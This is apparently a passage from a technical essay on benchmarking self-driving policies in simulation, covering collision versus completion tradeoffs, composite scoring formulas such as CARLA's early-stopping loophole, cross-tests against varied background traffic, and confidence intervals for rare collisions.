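Hu and colleagues provide a case in which the ratio, too, is better for the car that gets stuck. Their program, CLRE, takes the path that a learned planner proposes and searches for better ones nearby. A progress term in its objective rewards distance covered along the route. A separate feasibility test rejects any path that would bring the car within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position. To measure what each part contributes, they removed one part at a time and tested the program on 36 short routes from Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, with VAD as the planner.

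| Version | Collisions | Completed routes | Collisions per km | Collisions per 100 completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 10 | 22 | 3.18 | 45 |
| Without the progress term | 2 | 15 | 0.79 | 13 |
| Without the feasibility test | 17 | 20 | 5.40 | 85 |

Without the progress term, collisions fell from 10 to 2 and average speed fell from 2.43 to 1.64 m/s. Collisions per kilometre fell by about 75% and collisions per completed route by about 71%, so the improvement remains after either adjustment for the shorter distance. Hu and colleagues still advise caution, because a stalled car may never reach the part of the route where the conflict happens.

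The layout of the routes makes this a serious worry. According to Zimmerlin and colleagues, each Bench2Drive route is about 150 metres long and contains one dangerous situation. A car that stops 70 metres in adds 70 easy metres to the distance driven and avoids the only part of the route that could have tested it. Dividing by distance corrects for how far the car went but not where it stopped. A tester could instead mark where the conflict begins in each scene and report how many drives reached that point, along with the collision rate among those drives.

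The effect of removing the feasibility test is much easier to interpret. Without it, the car covered the same distance to within 0.2%, but had seven more collisions and completed two fewer routes. Stalling can't explain that difference, though 36 routes is a small sample.

Hu and colleagues don't say whether a learned model controlled the other vehicles, and CARLA's traffic is typically rule-based, according to Distelzweig and colleagues. The problem would arise in any kind of traffic, however, because it depends only on whether the ego vehicle reaches the place where it could crash.

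### Better on both, or better on one

One policy dominates another if it does better on both rates, or better on one and equally well on the other. The full version of CLRE dominates the version without the feasibility test. In the IDM traffic of Interactive1k, the hybrid dominates IDM, PDM and SMART. On these two rates, a reader can therefore prefer the hybrid to those three without deciding how bad a collision is.

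Self-play is the only policy of the five that the hybrid doesn't dominate, because self-play completes 3.5 more trips in every 100. It also causes 3.2 more collisions. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how many completed trips a collision is worth. If k stands for that number, each policy's value is

value = completion rate − k × at-fault collision rate

Self-play beats the hybrid only if k is below 3.5 / 3.2 (about 1.1). Few people would accept an extra collision for one extra completed trip, so the hybrid is the easy choice even though neither policy is better on both rates.

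Without the hybrid, choosing between self-play and IDM would be harder. Self-play completes 64.8 more trips per 100 than IDM and causes 2.3 more collisions, so it is the better choice if k is below 28. Whether a collision is worse than 28 unfinished trips depends on the kind of collision and on what happens to a car that gets stuck. It also depends on who is asked, because passengers and the operator get most of the benefit of a completed trip, while a collision can injure people in other cars.

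A parked car has a collision rate and a completion rate of zero, so no policy that ever causes a collision can dominate it. If k is above 96, the parked car even has a higher value than the hybrid. That ranking can be reasonable, since a developer whose policy causes a collision in 0.8% of difficult scenes may well decide to keep it off the road for now.

The same calculation is less favorable to CLRE's progress term, which added seven completed routes but also eight collisions. By these counts, the term is worth having only if a collision is less bad than an unfinished route. Hu and colleagues correctly conclude that the term is important for progress along the route, but a reader who cares more about collisions could reasonably prefer the version without it, or neither version.

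Some testers may find it easier to set limits than to choose k. For instance, they could accept only policies with an at-fault collision rate below 1%, then pick the one that completes the most trips. Of the five policies, only the hybrid would qualify. A policy that never moves the car would also meet this limit, so testers need a minimum completion rate too.

### What a single score does with the two rates

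Benchmarks usually rank policies by one number, and whoever writes the formula for it has already made the judgement about k. BehaviorBench's score for one drive is

score = (1 − F) · (1 − R) · G · (0.2 · comfort + 0.5 · alignment + 0.3 · centring)

F is 1 if the ego caused a collision, R is 1 if it left the road and G is 1 if it reached its goal. Otherwise, each is 0. Comfort depends on how often the ego accelerates, brakes or swerves hard. Alignment is the share of time steps in which it points within 15° of the lane's direction, and centring depends on its average distance from the middle of the lane.

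Distelzweig and colleagues multiply the outcomes so that any one failure reduces the score to zero. But a BehaviorBench drive ends at the first collision or departure from the road, so a car that crashes doesn't reach its goal anyway. The factors for collisions and leaving the road therefore change almost nothing. A crash lowers the score exactly as much as a timeout does, so IDM's score would have been the same if all its timeouts had been crashes.

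This affects the published ranking. In IDM traffic on Interactive1k, SMART scores 28.1 and PDM 24.1, although SMART caused over eight times as many collisions. SMART finished more trips, and the formula scores a car that waited the same as one that hit someone.

Driving style can also outweigh completed trips in the overall score. On the random scenes, self-play finished 92.2% of drives and PDM 67.7%, with similar at-fault rates of 1.4% and 1.2%. PDM still scored higher, 63.9 against 59.9, because it drove more smoothly and kept to its lane. The hybrid has the highest score in both sets of scenes, but it uses the scoring formula to choose among the self-play actions, an advantage the other policies don't have.

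nuPlan's score separates a crash from a slow drive. As Hagedorn and colleagues describe it, a weighted combination of progress, time to collision and comfort is subject to multipliers that fall to zero after an at-fault collision or a departure from the drivable area. Slow progress therefore costs some of the points and a crash costs all of them.

Similar total scores can come from very different driving. On interPlan, a set of 80 hand-designed scenes that uses nuPlan's scoring, Distelzweig and colleagues report totals of 41.7 for PDM and 42.1 for self-play. Self-play covered more of the route on average (70%, compared with 45% for PDM) but scored much lower for comfort (11 out of 100, compared with 94).

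CARLA's public leaderboard multiplies route completion by a penalty. Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers, so unlike a completion rate it gives credit for an unfinished trip. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty on one route is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ · nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j. The coefficient cⱼ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light.

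A car that hits one vehicle and finishes the route scores 100 / 1.7 = 58.8. A policy that did this on every route would beat one that drove half its routes perfectly and never started the others, which would average 50. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that stops halfway without a collision. These rankings also reflect judgements about k, which a reader of the leaderboard may not share.

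### How stopping early raised CARLA scores

Until March 2025, CARLA multiplied the penalties together. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with a vehicle multiplied the score by 0.6. Suppose a policy hits one vehicle in every tenth of a long route and commits no other infractions:

| Share of route covered | Collisions | Score under the old formula | Score under the current formula |
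|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the old formula, this policy would score 12 times as much by stopping after a fifth of the route as by finishing it. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) also notes that the score could fall as a car covered more of the route, especially on long routes.

Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out the best place to stop. If each kilometre multiplies the score by an average of I, a car that covers a share x of a route L kilometres long can expect a score of about

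100 · x · I^(xL)

The driving score is highest after −1/ln I kilometres, unless the route is shorter than that. The researchers' own car had an I of 0.43, so the best distance was 1.18 kilometres on routes more than ten kilometres long. They programmed it to stop after 1.5 kilometres. In one comparison, averaged over three evaluations, its route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5% and its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although the car hadn't learned to drive any better.

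They went on to place first and second in the two tracks of the 2024 CARLA Challenge, and argued that the formula forced competitors to stop early. No good entry covered more than 18.1% of the distance on the leaderboard's secret routes, so they infer that all of these entries stopped early, on purpose or in effect. Some may have got stuck instead. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) gives the top score as only 6.8 out of 100.

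CARLA's organisers said the strategy went against the spirit of the leaderboard and introduced the current formula to make it ineffective. The formula succeeds if infractions occur at a steady rate, because the score then always rises with distance.

Stopping can still raise the expected score when the danger is concentrated in one place ahead. Suppose a car has covered 90% of its route without an infraction and the last tenth contains a double merge. If it stops, it scores 90. If it finishes the route but hits one vehicle, it scores 58.8, slightly less than the 60 it would have scored under the old formula. Leaving other penalties aside, stopping gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of that collision is above 24%. A policy would have to recognise the danger in advance to benefit, but one trained to maximise the score might learn to do so.

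Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a different remedy, to multiply route completion by the average penalty per kilometre. A car with a steady infraction rate then doubles its score by driving twice as far. PlanT 2.0 uses this version for long routes.

A composite score can also rise when one rate improves and the other worsens, even without any deliberate stopping. When Hu and colleagues added CLRE to the DriveTransformer planner on 11 routes, its driving score rose from 39.2 to 52.3. Collisions fell from 20 to 5, but route completion also fell, from 85.4% to 71.1%. With VAD on all 220 Bench2Drive routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and route completion rose from 55.7% to 71.5%. The driving score rose by about 13 points in both cases, so only the separate figures show that route completion fell in the first and rose in the second.

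### What neither rate records

A scraped bumper and a fatal crash each add one to the collision count. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* argues that driving metrics generally lack a way to compare the severity of different failures. CARLA's coefficients partly reflect severity because they depend on what the car hit, but they don't depend on its speed. A car at 15 m/s has nine times the kinetic energy of the same car at 5 m/s. Testers can record the relative speed at impact and report collisions in bands, such as below 2 m/s, 2 to 8 m/s, and above 8 m/s.

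Near misses don't appear in either rate. On interPlan, PDM and self-play scored 91 and 90 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, but 90 and 65 for keeping a safe time to collision. Self-play came close to hitting others far more often, and some of those near misses would have been crashes with slightly slower brakes or less alert traffic.

Comfort scores need the same care as collision rates, because a stationary car rides smoothly. IDM scored 94 for comfort on Interactive1k while finishing 15% of its trips. Self-play scored 28, meaning it committed nearly three-quarters of the possible comfort violations. To keep stalled cars from scoring well, Hu and colleagues measured braking and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, only while the car was moving faster than 0.5 m/s.

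A policy can also break traffic laws and still reach its goal without a collision. BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs, so its results can't show whether a policy would obey them. CARLA penalises running a red light, and nuPlan checks whether the car drives in the permitted direction. On interPlan, self-play scored 61 out of 100 on this direction check and PDM scored 100.

Finally, the ego can complete its own trip while delaying or endangering other drivers. Zhou and colleagues cite reports from around 2018 of Waymo cars holding up lines of vehicles on small roads until some drivers overtook illegally. They also report that 57% of automated-car crashes in California in 2018 were rear-end collisions and 29% were sideswipes, all by other cars, and they blame the automated cars' excessive caution. The percentages alone don't establish that, since they aren't compared with how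 often other drivers hit human-driven cars. But a car that brakes for no reason puts the driver behind it at risk, and under most fault rules a resulting crash wouldn't count against the policy.

CARLA's penalty for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic addresses some of this. If the background traffic reacts to the ego, the tester can measure the ego's effect on it more directly by running each scene a second time with an ordinary traffic agent in the ego's place, heading for the same goal. The tester can then compare how many social vehicles arrive, how long they take and how often they hit each other. If the ego waits 20 seconds at the end of a double merge with eight cars behind it, it delays those cars by up to 160 seconds in total, even if it then finds a gap and completes its trip on time.

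## Repeating the test with different traffic

A policy's collision and completion rates apply only to the traffic used in the test. In a cross-test, the tester runs every policy in every kind of traffic, with the same scenes and starting positions each time. The results form a matrix with a row for each policy, a column for each traffic agent and both rates in each cell. Only the background traffic changes along a row, so a large difference between two cells in the same row must come from the traffic.

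The matrix should include traffic that the policy didn't train with, because a good result in familiar traffic is weak evidence that the policy will do well in other traffic.

Fast simulators have made cross-tests practical. Distelzweig and colleagues ran five policies in eight kinds of traffic on two sets of 1,000 scenes, a total of 80,000 drives. At about 1.8 seconds per drive, the speed they measured with IDM vehicles, one processor core would need 41 hours. The same drives would take 25 days in nuPlan. Learned traffic takes longer in either simulator.

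### Five policies in unfamiliar traffic

The table below shows part of the matrix for Interactive1k, the set of difficult scenes. Each cell gives the at-fault collision rate, then the completion rate, both in percent. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested the normal driving style and a mixture of styles, and those results all lie between those for aggressive and cautious traffic.

| Policy | Self-play traffic | IDM | SMART | Log replay | Aggressive | Cautious |
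|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5 / 96.9 | 4.0 / 80.2 | 4.6 / 81.5 | 21.2 / 63.7 | 3.6 / 79.3 | 5.1 / 69.6 |
| Hybrid | 0.3 / 95.3 | 0.8 / 76.7 | 2.3 / 84.0 | 11.5 / 70.2 | 1.9 / 73.9 | 3.6 / 60.1 |
| SMART | 3.5 / 41.2 | 14.3 / 34.0 | 4.3 / 44.7 | 8.7 / 46.4 | 17.9 / 28.7 | 35.7 / 12.0 |
| PDM | 0.9 / 30.6 | 1.7 / 24.8 | 1.0 / 31.2 | 3.1 / 21.2 | 3.4 / 21.3 | 6.9 / 8.7 |
| IDM | 1.5 / 21.0 | 1.7 / 15.4 | 1.5 / 16.0 | 3.6 / 12.4 | 6.9 / 11.4 | 11.1 / 5.5 |

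When tested among copies of itself, the self-play policy causes a collision in one in 200 drives and completes nearly all its trips. It performs much worse in other traffic. Among IDM vehicles, it causes eight times as many collisions and fails to finish one in five trips. Under log replay, it causes a collision in more than one in five drives.

Self-play traffic is easier for all the planners, which explains part of this gap. PDM, the rule-based planner, never trained with self-play vehicles, yet its at-fault rate is also lower among them than among IDM vehicles (0.9% compared with 1.7%). SMART's rate among self-play vehicles is a quarter of its rate among IDM vehicles. Self-play vehicles may be good at avoiding a badly driven ego. They also tend to reach their goals, and the simulator then removes them, which leaves fewer vehicles on the road.

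The other rows therefore help to separate the effect of familiar traffic from the effect of easy traffic. When the traffic changes from self-play to IDM, PDM completes 5.8 fewer trips per 100, IDM 5.6 fewer and SMART 7.2 fewer. The self-play policy completes 16.7 fewer. Roughly six or seven of those trips may reflect harder traffic, and the other ten or so suggest that the policy had adapted to the traffic it trained with. The hybrid, which uses the self-play policy in difficult moments, completes 18.6 fewer.

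SMART, which learned from recorded drivers, completes more trips under log replay than in any other traffic, whereas the self-play policy completes its fewest there.

Cautious traffic is more dangerous than aggressive traffic for all five policies. Even IDM, which brakes perfectly for the vehicle ahead, causes collisions in 11.1% of drives among cautious vehicles. The reason isn't clear from the published rates, but cautious vehicles sometimes reverse or stop for a whole episode, and hitting a stationary car always counts as the ego's fault. Making traffic more aggressive may therefore not make the test more demanding.

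The self-play figures are slightly too favorable, because the detailed rates probably come from one of the better training runs. Distelzweig and colleagues trained the policy three times and published the average overall score. The score reported with the detailed rates is higher than that average in every kind of traffic, for example 47.8 instead of 45.1 among IDM vehicles and 39.7 instead of 37.1 under log replay. The main pattern doesn't depend on the choice of run, because the average scores for self-play and IDM traffic differ by 14 points and the standard deviation between runs is only 1 to 3 points.

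### Conventions that only copies share

The training reward helps to explain why a policy would adapt to its copies. Under the plain reward used here, reaching the goal earns 1 point, and a collision costs 0.5 points plus a tenth of the vehicle's speed in m/s. Suppose the ego is in a double merge at 10 m/s and will run out of time unless it takes a tight gap. If the driver behind the gap makes room with probability p and otherwise there is a crash, taking the gap is worth

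p − 1.5 · (1 − p)

points on average, while waiting is worth nothing. Taking the gap pays if p is above 0.6.

Among copies that make room 99% of the time, taking the gap is worth 0.975 points, so training makes it more likely. The vehicle behind learns from the same encounters. Because the cars it meets always pull in, it learns to slow down early and avoid the 1.5-point penalty. Each habit increases the points gained from the other, and soon all the copies merge and yield in the same way. If the policy then meets drivers who make room only half the time, it still takes the gap, even though doing so is now worth −0.25 points.

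The network has a memory of earlier steps, so in principle it could detect that the car behind isn't slowing and pull back. But learning to do this has almost no benefit if the cars it trains with always slow down.

More self-play training doesn't remove the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved at intervals during training, up to 100 billion vehicle steps. Every version had an at-fault rate close to zero when driving among copies of itself. Among IDM vehicles, the rate was about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement. The gap was even larger for a second policy, whose reward also covered comfort and lane position. Longer training probably doesn't help because self-play mostly repeats encounters between vehicles that already cooperate, and as they get better at cooperating, they have fewer of the failed merges that would teach a policy to expect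 uncooperative vehicles.

GigaFlow's varied reward weights address this. A neighbour with a small collision penalty may close the gap, while one with a large penalty may open it. The policy in the example above would therefore have a reason to watch the car behind before committing.

Distelzweig and colleagues call this approach highly effective but list as drawbacks its long training run and having to choose a range of reward weights instead of a single reward. The Waymax test described earlier supports the method, since GigaFlow had not trained with IDM vehicles, yet its developers blamed it for only five collisions in that test.

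It is less clear that varied rewards work at a smaller scale. The reward-conditioned policy in BehaviorBench, set to its normal style, caused collisions in 3.7% of drives among IDM vehicles on Interactive1k, only slightly less than the plain policy's 4.0%. The two policies also differ in their rewards and in how they control the car, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying the rewards. The Tartu policies' over-reliance on cooperative neighbours is another reason for doubt. Running the reward-conditioned policy as the ego in all eight kinds of traffic would be a better test, but Distelzweig and colleagues report its results only among IDM vehicles.

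### Replayed cars that cannot brake

The self-play policy did worst under log replay, but a replayed car keeps going even when a human driver would have braked. Li and colleagues measured how many collisions this adds. They ran four planners, all trained on recorded driving, in their simulator, AETHER. They ran each episode once with replayed vehicles and once with vehicles that react, giving 656 pairs of runs.

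The reactive vehicles follow their recorded paths and speeds until something blocks them. They then brake according to the IDM formula and afterwards catch up with their recorded schedule. This traffic is rule-based, and Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether it matches real driving. The table counts the episodes with each kind of collision.

| Planner | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
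|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Collisions that weren't the ego's fault fell from 195 to 9. Under replay, 98% of these collisions were rear-end, and only 6% came after the ego had braked harder than 4 m/s². In most of the others, the ego had presumably just fallen behind the human driver's recorded position, and the recorded car behind it kept going and hit it.

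At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139. The difference of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10) could be due to chance. The reactive version also adds vehicles when fewer than five are moving near the ego, so any real increase might come from busier roads instead of from the reactions.

Counting every collision would have led a tester to the wrong conclusion about VAD. With the two kinds of collision added together, VAD has the fewest of the four planners under replay (70) and the most in reactive traffic (46), although some episodes may be counted under both kinds. The planners' overall driving scores rank them in the same order under replay and in reactive traffic.

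The at-fault results also differ from those for self-play in BehaviorBench, where the rate drops from 21.2% under replay to 4.0% among IDM vehicles. The training method may explain the difference. Replay seems to disadvantage policies most when they depend on other vehicles making room, as the self-play policy does, because replayed vehicles never make room. The planners in AETHER learned from recordings of people, as did SMART, whose at-fault rate also rises when IDM vehicles replace replayed ones, from 8.7% to 14.3%.

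Some researchers still prefer to test only with replay. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, train their ego among both reacting and replayed vehicles but evaluate it only among replayed ones. They argue that with reactive vehicles, the results would depend on the accuracy of the traffic model as well as the ego's performance, whereas a recording is the same for everyone.

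Replay is easier to reproduce, but the results from AETHER show that it has its own confound, because a collision can result from either the ego's mistake or a recorded car's inability to respond. Yadav and Meisen's training teaches the ego to steer back to the human driver's path after it drifts, and it cut collisions by up to 79.5% at dense intersections. But an ego that stays close to the recorded path is also less likely to be where a replayed car is about to go, so some of the improvement might disappear in traffic that can brake. Running the same comparison with reactive vehicles would show how much.

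Results can vary just as much with reactive traffic. When Li and colleagues replaced their reactive traffic with three ordinary IDM vehicles, the collision outcome changed in 52% of UniAD's episodes and 45% of TransFuser's, compared with 5 to 6% when they repeated the original test. UniAD's overall score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. There was also less traffic after the replacement, so these figures overstate the effect of the traffic's driving behaviour alone.

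### Learned traffic in nuPlan: two opposite results

Two research groups have replaced nuPlan's IDM traffic with learned models, and they reached opposite conclusions about learned policies.

Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART for every social vehicle. On Val14, a set of 1,090 mostly ordinary scenes, nearly all scores fell. PlanTF, a policy trained by imitation, dropped from 77 to 72 out of 100. Policies trained purely by imitation lost 5.2 points on average, and rule-based ones lost 2.0. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are.

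In nuPlan-R, Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM traffic with their diffusion agents. On Test14-Hard, four of the five learned policies scored higher, including PlanTF, which rose from 60.34 to 73.41. The rule-based policies scored lower. Peng and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic inflates the scores of rule-based planners and hides the strengths of learned ones.

Val14 is easier than Test14-Hard, so these two results for PlanTF aren't directly comparable. But Hagedorn and colleagues also tested on Test14-Hard, where the disagreement remains:

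| Policy driving the ego | IDM traffic (Hagedorn) | SMART traffic (Hagedorn) | IDM traffic (Peng) | nuPlan-R traffic (Peng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 69 | 64 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 76 | 74 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 | 72 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 62 | 55 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
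| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 | 41 | 42.8 | 46.1 |

The two groups' scores in IDM traffic are within about 1.5 points of each other for every policy in the table, so the groups must have used nearly the same scenes, planners and scoring. Their learned traffic differs, and that is enough to change which planner wins. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points among SMART vehicles but loses to it by 8 in nuPlan-R.

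A possible cause is that most of the other vehicles in nuPlan-R repeat their recorded drives, since only a selected few react. The row for the replayed human driver suggests this. That ego repeats the recorded drive without reacting to anything, so it does best when the other vehicles do the same, and it gains 17 points in nuPlan-R.

If replayed vehicles are behind the result, then switching from IDM traffic to pure log replay should help and hurt the same policies as switching to nuPlan-R does. Hagedorn and colleagues list log-replay scores for Val14, and Peng and colleagues also tested on Test14-Random, another set of mostly ordinary scenes. The changes from IDM traffic are very similar:

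| Policy driving the ego | IDM to log replay, Val14 | IDM to nuPlan-R, Test14-Random |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | +14 | +18 |
| PlanTF | +8 | +6 |
| Diffusion Planner | +7 | +5 |
| GC-PGP | +3 | +3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 0 | −1 |
| PDM-Closed | 0 | −1 |
| IDM | −1 | −2 |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, and except for the replayed driver, each policy's change differs by no more than about 2 points between them. The effect of nuPlan-R on scores is much closer to that of log replay than to that of the SMART traffic. Under log replay, an ego vehicle tends to score higher if it drives roughly where the human did, which imitation policies learn to do. A rule-based planner that drives more slowly or takes a different path meets vehicles that do not adjust to it.

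This is strong evidence but not proof. Very realistic agents could produce the same pattern, because vehicles that drove exactly like people would also stay close to the recording as long as the ego did. The model also receives a goal for each vehicle. If these goals come from the recordings, they would pull even the reactive vehicles towards their recorded positions. Peng and colleagues could settle the question by rerunning the test with more of the vehicles reactive, up to all of them. If PlanTF's advantage shrinks as the number rises, the advantage came from the replay.

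The delayed reactions and lack of random variation described earlier weaken the SMART result. But the replayed human driver's drop from 69 to 64 doesn't show that SMART drives badly. The replayed driver can't react when the traffic differs from the recording, so it can hit even well-driven vehicles.

SMART traffic also isn't harder in every type of scene. Hagedorn and colleagues found that scores fell less, or rose, in lane changes and turns, where SMART vehicles can respond to a car beside them. When the IDM planner drove the ego vehicle, switching from IDM to SMART traffic raised its score by up to 12% in some types of scene.

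Overall scores don't show how much of the disagreement is about crashes. Hagedorn and colleagues report that the parts of the score that fell most in SMART traffic were time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions. Peng and colleagues report the share of scenes with a score above zero, in which the ego avoided serious failures such as an at-fault crash, leaving the road or making almost no progress. On Test14-Hard, this share was 79.4% for PlanTF and 80.9% for PDM-Closed. PlanTF failed slightly more often, so its 6-point lead in the overall score comes from how well it drove in the scenes where it avoided serious failure. Peng and colleagues don't give the same figure for IDM traffic, so their results don't show whether PlanTF failed less often when the traffic changed.

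### Does the score reward staying near the log?

A third group, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), has proposed in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* that part of the shift comes from how benchmarks calculate scores. They call a rule log-coupled if its result can change when the recording changes but the driving doesn't. For example, one of their rules counts a violation whenever the ego vehicle is more than 2.4 metres from the human driver's recorded position at the same moment, so a car that drives perfectly in the next lane violates it continuously.

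One paper compared its planner with a replay of the human driver in 150 Waymo scenarios, using 25 rules. On the 16 safety and traffic rules that don't refer to the recording, the planner was 0.04 percentage points worse on average. On the two rules that do, it was 10.1 points worse. With all 25 rules combined, the planner lost to the human replay in 44 scenarios and won in 32. On the 16 rules alone, it lost in 30 and won in 34.

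Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that this explains part, but not all, of the shift in the nuPlan results. As traffic reacts more, the scene moves further from the recording and the human's path becomes harder to follow, so any log-coupled rule deducts more points even if the ego drives just as well.

The explanation doesn't fit nuPlan well. Hajieghrary and colleagues checked its closed-loop score and found no log-coupled rule. They ran their experiment only among IDM vehicles, so they didn't measure whether the penalty grows in learned traffic. If the effect were large, PlanTF's score should have fallen in nuPlan-R's more reactive traffic, but it rose by 13 points.

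The replayed human driver matches the recording perfectly in any traffic, so a log-coupled rule can never lower its score. Yet on Test14-Hard its score falls by 5 points among SMART vehicles and rises by 17 in nuPlan-R. Other parts of the score, such as collisions or time to collision, must therefore be able to cause shifts of this size.

The explanation may still matter for one part of nuPlan's score, which compares the ego's progress with the human driver's. An ego in slower traffic can drive well and still cover less of the human's route. Progress was among the parts that fell most in Hagedorn and colleagues' test. This comparison could explain some of the drop in score among SMART vehicles, but not the gains in nuPlan-R. The recording probably affects those gains through the replayed traffic rather than the scoring rules.

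The idea applies more directly to completion rates. In BehaviorBench the goal is the place the human driver reached in the recorded traffic, so the completion rate is itself log-coupled by Hajieghrary and colleagues' definition. An ego behind slow, cautious vehicles may be unable to reach that goal in the same time, however well it drives. The self-play policy completes 69.6% of its trips in cautious traffic and 80.2% among IDM vehicles, and part of that difference may come from a time limit that no careful driver could meet. A tester can check this by repeating the slow-traffic tests with a longer time limit. If the completion rate recovers, the ego was failing only because it ran out of time.

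### Reporting the matrix

An average over all the columns is a poor summary because it depends on which traffic the tester included. Across BehaviorBench's eight kinds of traffic, the self-play policy has an average at-fault rate of 6.1%, which drops to 4.0% without log replay. Four of the eight columns come from a single reward-conditioned network, so that network gets half the weight in the eight-column average.

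It is more informative to separate the traffic that the policy trained with, unfamiliar traffic that reacts, and log replay. For the self-play policy and the hybrid on Interactive1k, the summary would be:

| | Self-play policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Training traffic: at fault / completed | 0.5% / 96.9% | 0.3% / 95.3% |
| Unfamiliar reactive traffic: range of at-fault rates | 3.6–5.1% | 0.8–3.6% |
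| Unfamiliar reactive traffic: range of completion rates | 69.6–81.5% | 60.1–84.0% |
| Worst at-fault rate in reactive traffic | 5.1% (cautious) | 3.6% (cautious) |
| Worst completion rate in reactive traffic | 69.6% (cautious) | 60.1% (cautious) |
| Log replay: at fault / completed | 21.2% / 63.7% | 11.5% / 70.2% |

The self-play policy's at-fault rate is fairly steady at about 4 or 5% in six kinds of unfamiliar traffic, including IDM, SMART and the aggressive drivers, but it is only 0.5% among copies of itself. The hybrid's rate varies more. The lowest of its six results is 0.8%, among IDM vehicles, which are the traffic that most benchmarks use.

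A report of the worst case should name the traffic that produced it, because the two rates can be worst in different traffic. With log replay included, the hybrid has its highest at-fault rate among replayed vehicles and its lowest completion rate among cautious ones. A worst case also matters only if the traffic passed the checks described earlier. Absurd driving by the surrounding vehicles can make any policy fail, and the cautious agents that stop for a whole episode are close to absurd.

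The spread matters most when it changes which policy is better. Among IDM vehicles, as calculated earlier, the self-play policy is better than the hybrid only for someone who thinks a collision is about as bad as one unfinished trip. In cautious traffic, it completes 9.5 more trips per 100 than the hybrid and causes 1.5 more collisions, so the break-even point is about six unfinished trips per collision. Someone who thinks a collision is as bad as five unfinished trips would therefore choose the hybrid based on the IDM test and the self-play policy based on the cautious-traffic test. Under log replay, the hybrid has both a better collision rate and a better completion rate.

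The report should also state which traffic each policy saw in training, including traffic that its developers used for tuning. A rule-based planner isn't trained, but developers who adjust it until it scores well among IDM vehicles have still fitted it to that traffic. The effect of familiar traffic may appear only in some scenes. CaRL, a reinforcement learning policy trained among IDM vehicles, lost only 3 points on Test14-Hard when Hagedorn and colleagues switched the traffic to SMART. Its score fell from 66 to 29 in lane changes through dense traffic, although that test had only ten scenes, and its scores rose in lighter traffic.

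Some background traffic is more unfamiliar to a policy than other traffic. BehaviorBench's aggressive and cautious agents use a separate network from the plain self-play policy, but they also learned by self-play in the same simulator, so they may behave similarly in some ways. SMART learned from recordings of people and IDM follows a formula, so they are better candidates for unfamiliar traffic. If the tester can add only one column of results, it should be for the traffic that has least in common with the policy's training.

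## Working out how certain the rates are

Every cell in a cross-test is a rate estimated from a limited number of drives. The rate would be somewhat different with another 1,000 scenes of the same kind, another random draw of the traffic's behaviour, or another training run of the policy. A confidence interval shows how far the estimate may be from the true rate, but only for the kinds of variation included in the calculation.

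### What zero collisions allow

If a policy's true collision rate is p, the chance of no collisions in n independent drives is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the one-sided 95% upper limit. For large n it is close to 3/n.

| Drives without a collision | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
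| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

The zero collision rates that Zhou and colleagues found over ten episodes therefore rule out very little.

### An interval for each rate

The usual textbook interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare events. For two collisions in 1,000 drives it runs from −0.08% to 0.48%, and for zero collisions it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With p̂ for the measured rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

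[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The table applies this to three of the policies that Distelzweig and colleagues tested among IDM vehicles on Interactive1k.

| Policy | At-fault collisions in 1,000 drives | 95% interval | Completed trips | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 17 | 1.1–2.7% | 154 | 13.3–17.8% |
| Self-play | 40 | 3.0–5.4% | 802 | 77.6–82.6% |
| Hybrid | 8 | 0.4–1.6% | 767 | 74.0–79.2% |

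The collision-rate intervals for IDM and self-play don't overlap, so the choice of scenes is unlikely to explain the difference. The intervals for IDM and the hybrid overlap, but that doesn't prove the two are equally safe. If the two sets of drives are treated as independent, the interval for the 0.9-point difference runs from −0.1 to 1.9 points, which includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

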